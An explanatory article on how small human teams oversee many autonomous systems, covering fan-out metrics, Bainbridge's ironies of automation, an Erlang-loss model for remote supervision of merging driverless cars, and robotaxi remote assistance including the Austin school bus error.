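# Human oversight of many autonomous systems with few interventions: transport, critical infrastructure and finance

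## What minimal-intervention oversight is and what it can guarantee

In minimal-intervention oversight, people supervise autonomous systems by acting only at a few defined moments, called intervention points, and the systems run on their own in between. Fleet operators use it for driverless taxis, engineers use it for power stations and chemical plants, and brokers and exchanges use it for automated trading. In each case a small staff is responsible for many systems, which raises the question of how much safety they can provide.

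Minimal-intervention oversight lets machines run and calls a person in when a set condition, the trigger, occurs. It exists because the two obvious alternatives work badly. Assigning a supervisor to every machine uses up most of the labour that automation saves. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) start from this problem in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* and ask whether safety-critical systems can do without a human for each machine at all times. Having one supervisor watch many machines also works badly, because people are poor at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

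### Interventions and fallback states

A person at an intervention point may answer, approve, take over or stop.

Answering means supplying information while the machine keeps control. Engineers call this remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes such a service for robotaxis, in which agents respond to requests from the driving software rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. Approving means releasing an action that the system has prepared, as when a trader confirms an unusually large order that the software has held back. Taking over means controlling the machine directly, as a plant operator does after switching a process from automatic to manual. Taking over a vehicle in this way is remote driving, which demands far more of the person and the network than giving advice does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an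 inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey into seven American driverless-vehicle companies, reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Stopping means ending the activity altogether, as when a kill switch cancels a trading system's open orders and blocks new ones.

If nobody responds, or the machine cannot continue even with advice, it enters a fallback state, such as a parked car, a plant in shutdown or a halted market. For road vehicles the usual term is "minimal risk condition", which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. The term has never been fully settled. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found it ambiguous in the standard text on levels of driving automation. A May 2026 proposal to amend draft United Nations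 rules, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. "Mitigated" seems the better word, because a stopped car is safer than a moving one that cannot handle its situation, but not as safe as it could be.

How much a person can help depends on the grace period, the time a system stays safe without human action. Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system must stabilize it. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurized water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concludes that if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not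 build the process at all.

### How many systems one person can serve

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate for this number, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with neglect time, the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Each spell of neglect ends in an interaction, which costs the operator some effort, roughly measured in time. One robot therefore takes up the fraction

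interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

of a person's attention, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1.

A robot that runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes a tenth of a person's attention, so one person can serve ten of them.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the relation with simulated robots in mazes. Groups of eight people raced for prize money, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find, and the experimenters measured the average number of active robots. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off and tried again, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles within sensor range.

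| Robot type | Mean fan-out, 35% obstacles | Mean fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out rose with better robots and easier mazes, consistent with the equation. It also depended on the display. When the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people had to scroll, fan-out for the planning robots in the denser maze fell from 5.11 to 3.97. A supervision ratio, the number of systems per supervisor on duty, therefore depends on the whole working arrangement, including the machines, the environment and the display. An operator who moves the same machines to a harder environment should expect to need more staff.

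The experiments also revealed a lasting error in how neglect time was measured. Olsen and Wood had first timed how long a robot ran before it failed. The figures were too high because people redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust them with long errands. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the model by separating the time a robot can operate alone from the time its operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets only an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below it as belief and ability diverge. In that study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

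Waiting further reduces the number of drones one operator can handle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A drone may wait because the operator can solve only one complex problem at a time and is busy with another drone, or because the operator has not noticed its trouble. In the nine-minute example, one minute of waiting per episode cuts fan-out from 10 to 5.5. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, predicted capacity dropped by up to 67%, chiefly because operators had lost track of the situation. The drop was 36% even under management by exception, where the automation acts unless the operator objects and queues should be short. They also cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

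Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. By the simple formula, each car must then run alone for at least 42 times as long as an agent spends on a request. If a request takes 30 seconds, that is 21 minutes. The true requirement is somewhat lower because not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once. Outsiders cannot check whether the cars meet this requirement, because all seven companies in the Markey inquiry declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

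Fan-out has a more basic limit as a measure of safety. It is an average, so it doesn't show when requests bunch and systems have to wait. A robot waiting in a simulated maze loses only time, but waiting on a road or in a power station may be dangerous. Queueing theory can convert an average workload into the probability that no operator is free, but the standard calculations treat requests as independent. They fail under correlated demand, when one event makes many systems need help at once.

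### The chain from hazard to remedy

Having enough staff is only one of the conditions for preventing harm. The system or a monitor must flag the hazard, a person must be available in time, that person must respond correctly, and the resulting action must work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, oversight stops about 96% of hazards (0.99⁴). To stop 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

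Whether the links fail independently makes a limited difference to that figure. With four links that each succeed 99% of the time, the total must lie between 96%, if no two links ever fail on the same hazard, and 99%, if they always fail together. Failures that cluster in time are a greater danger. A power cut that leaves a hundred cars in difficulty within ten minutes also occupies the staff and may slow the network, so the 99% that engineers measured on ordinary days no longer applies when many cars need help at once.

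Each link can fail. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman regards frequent calls for help as a problem of cost and worries instead about the car that doesn't call because it is "driving confused without realizing it". Bainbridge describes a similar problem in industry, where an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend appears until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A person may also not be available soon enough. Hickert and colleagues allow five to eight seconds for someone to take safe control of a vehicle, which is a long time in motorway traffic. The person may also give a wrong answer. The Markey report cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect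 information from a remote agent, although the companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Even a correct decision may come too late or have too little effect. A kill switch, for example, cancels open orders but cannot reverse trades already made.

The 96% also leaves out the harm that interventions and fallback states cause. A car that stops in a traffic lane blocks the vehicles behind it, including ambulances, and other drivers may hit it. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives a count of 186 Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County so far that year. The car was stopped in 82 of them, though the count does not separate fallback stops from ordinary waits at a red light. A power plant that shuts down stops supplying the grid, and a halted market leaves people unable to sell. This harm grows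 with every false alarm. If a scheme causes a thousand needless stops for each real hazard it averts, it does no good overall once the average stop does a thousandth of the harm the hazard would have done.

### Bainbridge's argument

The discussion so far assumes that the operator's performance is fixed, but Bainbridge argues that automation itself makes it worse. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary set of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are the hardest tasks, and they come up when something has already gone wrong. Operators then need above-average skill and a below-average workload, and they probably lack both.

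Operators who rarely intervene lose their skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may now handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge decays too, because people recall best what they use often. The loss can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

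Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no such preparation and must act quickly on minimal information. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, human judgement is a weak test of its output. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible.

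She suggests modest remedies, such as having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Perhaps most awkwardly for minimal-intervention schemes, she concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies, mainly of process plants and cockpits, rather than an experiment of its own, and it concerns operators of a single process. It may apply less fully to a team that shares many machines. If each machine needs help once a year, a supervisor with one machine handles one case a year, while a team with forty machines handles forty. Bainbridge acknowledges that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice. But the team gets practice only with the kinds of problems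 that recur. Handling routine requests all day may leave it no better prepared for a rare emergency, and may make it slower to recognize one among the other requests.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Claims that such a scheme is safe come in four kinds, and people often take one for another.

A proof under a model shows that a bad outcome cannot happen if the model is correct. Hickert and colleagues compute how far each of two vehicles could travel at maximum acceleration within a given time, and call a supervisor if both could reach the merge point. On a one-lane road, with correct speeds and limits, the method cannot miss a possible collision at that point within that time. Safety filters, which override a controller just before recovery becomes impossible, rely on similar reasoning. Such proofs do not cover faulty sensors or vehicles that accelerate harder than the model allows.

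Under stated assumptions, the same paper also derives the probability that too few supervisors will be free when many cars share a pool of them, and it aims at reliabilities of up to 99.9999%. These figures describe whether a supervisor will be available, not whether a merge will be safe. The paper states that its method does not guarantee crash-free behaviour and that the system's ultimate safety still depends on human performance.

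Operating records of miles driven and crashes support a statistical bound, a value that the true crash rate is unlikely to exceed. Their great advantage is that they come from real machines, staff and networks. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* considers Waymo's reported 270 million driverless miles, to July 2026, enough for a rigorous comparison with human drivers, but warns that results from a few chosen routes, or with safety drivers aboard, may not carry over to a full service. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that existing robotaxi data reflect limited operating conditions. A good average over ordinary days is also weak evidence of how a service would perform in a city-wide emergency that has not yet happened.

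Finally, a legal duty obliges someone to make a system safe and to show that it is. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations regulation on automated driving was adopted on 24 June 2026. The regulation uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, demonstrate that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor them in service. Meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs record that the drafts relied more on these instruments than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach suits a technology that no fixed test could cover, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. Two competent reviewers could disagree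 about whether a remote team that misses four hazards in a hundred meets the "no unreasonable risk" standard, because the standard is not numerical.

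## One remote team for many merging cars: the MIT model

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have calculated how often no remote supervisor would be free when a driverless car needed one. Hickert and colleagues developed the theory in a 2021 preprint, published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2023, and a second paper applied it to a day of Californian traffic. Both papers cover only merging onto a highway. Merging happens at speed and depends on how other drivers react, but its location is predictable, so a control centre can prepare for it.

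In the MIT model, cars drive themselves between merges, and a remote operator takes the controls when a merge is risky. This is remote driving rather than remote assistance. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes such supervision at high speed as hypothetical, so the model's figures are not based on operating experience.

### When a car calls for a supervisor

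The trigger depends on how far each vehicle could travel within a fixed time, the horizon. A car that starts at speed v and accelerates at its maximum rate a covers, in time t, the distance

d = vt + ½at².

A supervisor takes control of the merging car if both it and a car on the highway could reach the merge point within the horizon. Otherwise, the two cannot collide there in that time, and the merging car continues autonomously.

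Suppose the highway car is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour), the merging car is travelling at 15, and both can accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared. Within five seconds, the highway car could cover about 169 metres and the merging car about 94. If the highway car is 200 metres from the merge point and the merging car is 80 metres away, the system would not call a supervisor, because the highway car could not reach the merge point within five seconds. With an eight-second horizon, the highway car could cover 288 metres, so the system would call a supervisor.

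The horizon has to give a person time to take over. The first paper uses five to eight seconds and the second uses five. To support five, the second cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which more than 80% of 520 mean takeover times were shorter than that, but a mean doesn't show how long the slower people in each group took. The second paper adds that drivers seldom accelerate as hard as they can, which should give the supervisor considerably more time. In the example the gain is small, because a highway car travelling at a steady 30 metres per second covers the 169 metres in 5.6 seconds.

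Both papers take their maximum accelerations from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for simulating ordinary driving. A more powerful highway car, accelerating by 3 metres per second every second, would cover 187.5 metres in five seconds, so the trigger might not fire for such a car 180 metres away. An operator who wanted the full guarantee would have to use the highest acceleration of any car on the road, and would get more calls.

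### The chance that nobody is free

All the supervisors share one pool of requests, and each request occupies one supervisor until the merge is over. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) also has each remote operator handle one vehicle at a time. If every supervisor is busy when a request arrives, the model counts the request as lost, because the merge is only seconds away and the request cannot wait. Telephone engineers faced the same problem with calls and lines, and the solution is named after one of them, Agner Krarup Erlang.

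The only inputs to the Erlang loss formula are the number of supervisors, k, and the offered load, a, which is the arrival rate of requests multiplied by the mean handling time. Suppose 10,000 cars an hour join a region's highways and 24% of them are driverless. If 40% of those meet a highway car within reach and each merge takes a supervisor 30 seconds, the centre receives 960 requests an hour. Handling them takes eight hours of supervisors' time, so the load is 8. Apart from the 24%, these figures come from Hickert and colleagues' examples.

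To derive the formula, let p_j be the share of time in which exactly j supervisors are busy. In the long run the number of busy supervisors rises from j to j + 1 as often as it falls back. It rises whenever a request arrives, at a rate λ. It falls whenever one of the j + 1 busy supervisors finishes, at a rate (j + 1)/τ, where τ is the mean handling time. Therefore

λ p_j = (j + 1) p_(j+1) / τ, or p_(j+1) = p_j × a/(j + 1), since a = λτ.

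Repeating this step from zero gives p_j = p_0 × a^j/j!. The shares for 0 to k busy supervisors must add up to 1, which fixes p_0. If requests arrive independently of one another at a steady rate, the share of requests that find everyone busy equals the share of time in which everyone is busy:

P_k = (a^k/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k/k!).

| Supervisors | Unserved at a load of 8 | Unserved at a load of 16 |
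|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24% | 55% |
| 12 | 5% | 34% |
| 15 | 0.9% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.016% | 6.4% |

At a load of 8, eight supervisors are just enough for the average workload, but they miss almost a quarter of the requests. Twenty supervisors miss about one request every six and a half hours. But if each merge takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the load doubles to 16 and the same 20 people miss about one request a minute. The share of requests missed is then 400 times larger. Both handling times lie within the range of 15 to 60 seconds that the first paper gives as plausible, so its staffing figures are only as reliable as its estimate of handling time, which nobody can yet check in service.

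A longer horizon has a similar drawback. Going from five to eight seconds gives each supervisor three more seconds to take over, but it also extends the highway car's reach by about 70%. If calls rise in proportion, a load of 8 becomes almost 14, and 20 supervisors leave about 2.5% of requests unserved instead of 0.016%.

The first paper also roughly estimates that one supervisor could handle 18 highway cars, even if people supervise every merge. A 15-mile trip at 50 miles per hour lasts 18 minutes and includes one merge, which takes a minute of a supervisor's time. This fan-out calculation assumes that requests arrive with no gaps or overlaps. With 144 cars and eight supervisors, the load is 8 and 24% of merges go unserved. Cutting that to 0.016% takes 20 supervisors, or about seven cars each.

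Both papers write the load as λ/μ, where λ is the rate at which requests arrive and μ is the rate at which one supervisor completes them. Both also require λ to be smaller than μ, which would limit the formula to loads below 1, although their own results involve dozens of supervisors. The condition is unnecessary because requests never wait in a loss system, so no queue can grow without end and the system has a steady state at any load. The second paper also defines its service parameter as the average time per request, but the formula needs the inverse. Multiplying the arrival rate by the mean handling time avoids both problems.

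Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, applied the same formula to remote drivers and point out that handling times affect the result only through their mean. It therefore doesn't matter that the proof assumes an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most common, even though the first paper concedes that this is unrealistic. The pattern of arrivals does affect the result.

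### Cars that make room for each other

Hickert and colleagues find that an operator gains more from reducing the number of calls than from hiring more supervisors. They compare three types of driverless car on a ring road. An unconnected car cannot communicate with other cars, so a merging car must treat it like a human driver who might do anything. A connected car transmits its planned path, which shrinks the stretch of road it might occupy from everywhere it could reach to roughly its own length, plus any safety buffer. A cooperating car also changes its speed to let others in.

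The benefit of cooperation comes from blocking. When the cooperating car nearest the merge point slows down, the cars behind it cannot get there first. Let d be a human-driven car's reach as a fraction of the ring, and let S cooperating cars occupy random positions. The chance that this human-driven car triggers a call then falls from d to

(1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) / (S + 1).

With a reach of one tenth and five cooperating cars, it falls by 22%, from 0.1 to 0.078. Human drivers tend to bunch up behind a car that slows down. When the paper accounts for this, the reduction grows to about 44% with five cooperating cars and 68% with fifteen.

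These moderate cuts have a large effect on reliability because the loss formula is so sensitive to load. In a scenario where 30% of all cars are driverless, a fixed team covers 99.9999% of requests if those cars cooperate and just over 90% if they don't. MIT News reports a ratio of one supervisor to 47 cars in the cooperative case. As driverless cars become more common, they make more requests but also give more help, so each supervisor can eventually look after more of them. Traffic is hardest to supervise when it is a roughly equal mix of human-driven and driverless cars.

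The calculation assumes that drivers following a cooperating car can respond safely when it slows or even stops on a highway. It doesn't count any rear-end collisions that might result. An operator would have to weigh those collisions against the risky merges avoided.

### A day on the freeways around Los Angeles

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, replaced the ring road with three real freeway networks. They took roadside vehicle counts for Wednesday 1 August 2018, worked out routes that would produce similar counts, and simulated the traffic second by second for 24 hours. The networks had 1,097 merge points, with 616 in Los Angeles County, 289 in San Bernardino County and 192 in Orange County. They simulated each of the three car types at 25%, 50% and 75% of traffic. Cooperation was gentler than in the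 theory, with cars moving into the next lane when there was space.

For each second, the researchers counted the driverless cars that met the trigger. The day's highest count is the number of supervisors needed to cover every risky merge. This count is stronger evidence than the loss formula because it doesn't assume independent requests, although it comes from one reconstructed weekday. The peaks for Los Angeles County are below, with the daily average in brackets.

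| Arrangement | 25% driverless | 50% driverless | 75% driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected cars, risky merges only | 32 (8.1) | 48 (16.2) | 67 (24.2) |
| Connected cars, risky merges only | 29 (7.0) | 41 (11.5) | 49 (13.0) |
| Cooperating cars, risky merges only | 25 (7.0) | 36 (11.3) | 38 (12.0) |
| Every merge supervised | 38 (10) | 60 (20) | 82 (30) |
| Every trip supervised throughout | 5,067 (2,653) | 10,181 (5,317) | 15,329 (7,953) |

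The average of 8.1 for unconnected cars at 25% is an offered load of about 8, as in the worked example. If that load had stayed constant all day, 32 simultaneous requests would practically never have occurred. They occurred because traffic varied, with a sharp afternoon spike in Los Angeles. An operator who staffed for the daily average would therefore have too few people when the roads were busiest. The paper's reliability calculations sensibly use the busiest hour, though even an hourly average can understate a ten-minute spike.

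Cooperation cut the Los Angeles peak by between 22% and 43% compared with unconnected cars. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. In San Bernardino County, with 50% of cars driverless, cooperating cars needed 33 supervisors, while connected cars that did not cooperate needed only 27. The paper suggests that cooperation may matter less on emptier roads. Across all three counties, cooperation reduced average traffic speed by at most about 3%.

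The paper also measures the gain in "nines" of reliability. Serving 99.9% of requests counts as three nines, and each further nine cuts the unserved share tenfold. Cooperating cars gained an average of 3.67 nines over unconnected ones. The gain was one nine at 25% driverless, four at 50% and six at 75%, so operators should expect the smallest benefit in the early years. The comparison favours cooperation because both fleets get a team sized for the cooperating one. In Los Angeles at 50% driverless, that meant 36 supervisors each, although the unconnected fleet had peaked at 48.

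### Where the 99% saving comes from

In the MIT model, cooperating cars supervised only at risky merges need over 99% fewer supervisors than a fleet in which one person watches each car for its whole freeway trip. In Los Angeles, with 25% of cars driverless, the peak number of supervisors falls from 5,067 to 25.

Almost none of this reduction comes from the trigger or from cooperation. Supervising every merge, risky or not, already brings the number down to 38. The trigger lowers it to 32, the cars' connections to 29 and cooperation to 25. Compared with supervising every merge, the reduction ranges from 34% to 73% across all the scenarios. That is still worthwhile, and it is a fairer measure of what the model contributes.

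The rest of the 99% comes from leaving the cars alone between merges, which is safe only if they can drive there without help. Hickert and colleagues assume the cars have baseline abilities, such as keeping in lane, but don't test this. Other kinds of driving clearly do lead to requests for help. According to a press report they cite, Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, and few of those can have been for highway merges. Constant one-to-one supervision is also a weak comparison for an established robotaxi service, since Waymo already has about 43 cars per remote agent. It is a better comparison for the cars on sale today that need an attentive driver at the wheel.

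### Combining teams

The second paper also saves staff by letting one team serve several counties. Under the loss formula, two regions with a load of 8 each need 20 supervisors apiece, or 40 in all, to keep the unserved share at 0.016%. A single team with the combined load of 16 needs only 32, because one region is often quiet when the other is busy. If the operator accepts an unserved share of just under 1%, separate teams need 30 people and a combined team needs 25. Combining teams saves more when the target is stricter, and Hickert and colleagues found this pattern when they pooled the supervisors of their three counties.

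They chose neighbouring counties partly because a shared team would face similar laws, driving habits and network delays. But neighbouring counties also share rush hours, storms and power cuts. The combined team of 32 has eight fewer people than the separate teams had in total. It copes well with chance differences between the regions, but those eight people would have helped in an emergency that affected both at once.

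### Requests that arrive together

The formula's assumption of independent requests is hardest to defend when one problem affects several cars. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree. The first car to reach it may ask for help, and the cars close behind may soon ask for the same reason.

They estimate how many more remote drivers such bunching would require in large American cities if 10% of vehicles were driverless. They assume that each car needs help once every 11,000 miles, that each request takes ten minutes, and that the centre must answer 99.9% of requests immediately. Greater Los Angeles would then need 83 remote drivers at peak times if requests were independent, 89 if bursty and 100 if highly bursty. In the highly bursty case, the variance in the number of simultaneous requests is four times its mean, whereas for independent requests the two are equal. Ordinary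 bunching therefore seems manageable, since even highly bursty requests require about 20% more staff than independent ones.

When requests are independent, the margin of spare staff grows only with the square root of the load, which makes big teams efficient. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) proves that when requests come in large batches, the margin must grow in proportion to the batch size. A team serving large batches may therefore be idle most of the time and still leave many people waiting.

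The extra nines of reliability look fragile when many cars call at once. At a load of 8, a team of 25 has 17 members free on average and leaves fewer than one request in a million unserved, or about seven a year if the load never changes. If a highway crash makes 40 cars call within a few seconds, about 23 of them would go unserved, more than the calculated total for three years. Robotaxi operators faced a surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

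### What happens after someone answers

Even perfect coverage would ensure only that a supervisor is available, and that person would still have to carry out the merge. Hickert and colleagues aim for the safety of a capable, attentive human driver and assume that a remote supervisor can match it. If takeovers succeed 99% of the time, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.9999% improves the overall success rate only from 98.9% to 99.0%. At that point, training supervisors or giving them a better view of the road would help far more than hiring more of them.

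A missed request, however, does not always lead to a crash. The trigger assumes maximum acceleration by both cars, and most of the merges it flags would probably go well without help. The model also gives the merging car no fallback state. If the car could slow down on the ramp and wait for a gap, some missed requests would cause only short delays, though it would then have to merge from a lower speed. The share of requests that go unserved is therefore a poor estimate of the crash rate and could be too high or too low.

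Hampshire and colleagues doubt that remote takeover can work in an emergency, because they think a person who must first grasp the scene over a network link cannot step in fast enough to prevent a sudden collision. They propose that software predict trouble 10 to 30 seconds ahead, show several possible versions of it to a group of remote drivers, and store their responses in the car for instant use. They acknowledge that real roads are far more complex than the simple laboratory problems on which the underlying techniques have worked. Their objection to remote takeover is weaker for merging than for most hazards, because a merge is foreseeable, but it still applies if the car ahead brakes hard just as the supervisor takes control.

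Work since 2024 appears to have extended the idea of shared remote drivers without testing the MIT figures on real supervisors. University of Michigan's *Not quite ready for autonomous taxis* (2024) reports a model of ride-hailing in which having more vehicles than remote drivers can shorten waits at busy times. A late response in that model delays a passenger by some minutes, while in the merging model it may cause a collision. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares remote-control interfaces for cars at road works. It also discusses how many vehicles one operator can manage, and how many more operators a centre needs when one vehicle requires a takeover. According to the paper, answering these questions will require measuring how people perform when several requests arrive at the same time.

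## Remote advice to robotaxis and the Austin school bus error

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about it. The agent gave a wrong answer, and the robotaxi drove past the bus. In the merging model, oversight fails when no supervisor is free, but in Austin it failed even though an agent was free and replied.

Much of the public detail about such services comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. The letters are on his website in a single file, which begins with Aurora's reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

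### From a request to an answer

Waymo's driving software sends a request for help when it encounters an ambiguous situation where more context might be useful, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to an available agent who has passed Waymo's test for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean. For others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Waymo's 2024 explanation of the service described agents watching live feeds from the car's exterior cameras. Agents at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also see the car's planned next move.

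The car keeps control while it waits for an agent's answer. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers. When an agent answers, the exchange takes seconds on average. Median network delay is 150 milliseconds each way for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half the agents work. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the agent probably spends most of the remaining time looking at the scene. The agent then returns to a common pool, and the next request may come from any car in the fleet.

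Waymo designs the software to reject an unsafe path and checks this in every release. In one of the company's videos, a car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over.

A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police, passengers in difficulty and towing. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car braked and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. If a car is stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road, a trained agent on the team can also use a tool that prompts it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed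 steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Waymo retrains and recertifies agents every six months, and immediately suspends the certification of anyone who makes a mistake until they have had remedial training. It scores agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including its training and whether agents were assisting the cars remotely rather than driving them. Such an audit can establish that Waymo follows its procedures, but not how often trained agents answer wrongly.

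### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote operators similarly begin by answering requests from a car or a passenger. They can give advice, change the route, restart the car's systems or move the car a short distance. As a last resort, they can drive it. An operator may take over only at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits the operator to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

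Delay matters much more when remote staff can steer the car, which Tesla alone among the seven companies allows. The Markey report says research has found that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. At the low speed of 10 miles per hour, a car travels only about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla also checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands, but it gave the senator no latency figures.

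| Company | Can remote staff drive? | One-way delay disclosed, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | None |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph | None |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst |

### What happened in Austin

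NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the light was good.

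An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the waiting robotaxi on its right and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

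The software detected the bus and requested help, and a human agent was available but responded incorrectly. The NTSB has not explained why. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

The robotaxi had stopped lawfully and was behaving better than the human drivers around it until the agent's answer led it to commit a violation. If nobody had replied, it would have stayed where it was for at least a little longer.

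### Why the right to reject advice did not help

Waymo's safeguard works when the car's sensors detect something that conflicts with the agent's advice, as they did with the cyclist. In Austin, the car had requested help because its software was uncertain about the signals, so the software had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. A check for obstacles might not have prevented the error either. The bus was on the other side of the street and four cars had just passed it, so the lane ahead may well have looked clear. The law requires drivers to wait even then, because a child may step out.

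The car can reject a remote adviser's advice, but it can catch only errors about which it has some information of its own. This check therefore offers good protection against a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but much less against a wrong answer to a question the car could not resolve itself. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published how much weight the software gave the adviser's reply, so this explanation is an inference from the sequence of events.

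The companies' fallback states are designed for cases where no answer arrives, so they don't solve this problem either. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds to its request, for example by leaving the freeway and stopping. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection. A wrong answer is harder to deal with because the car cannot tell it from a right one.

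One remedy would be to let a single agent keep the car stopped but require a second agent's agreement before it passes a school bus. A needless wait delays the car by a minute or so, while a wrong decision to proceed could kill a child. If each agent wrongly told the car to pass one bus in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would do so for one in a million. The true benefit would be smaller, because both agents would see the same pictures and perhaps answer the same confusing question. Alternatively, the car could wait until the bus drives away or withdraws its stop arms. It would then not rely on the agents at all, but it would still have to recognize when that had happened.

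### The violations that began in the software

The agent's mistake was one of a series of incidents, and the earlier ones had a different cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces them to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software sometimes classified a car stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

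Remote assistance offers little protection against a fault like this, in which the software makes a wrong decision with high confidence and never requests help. Koopman worries about this kind of fault. Waymo found the first such event through its own fleet monitoring, after the car had passed the bus.
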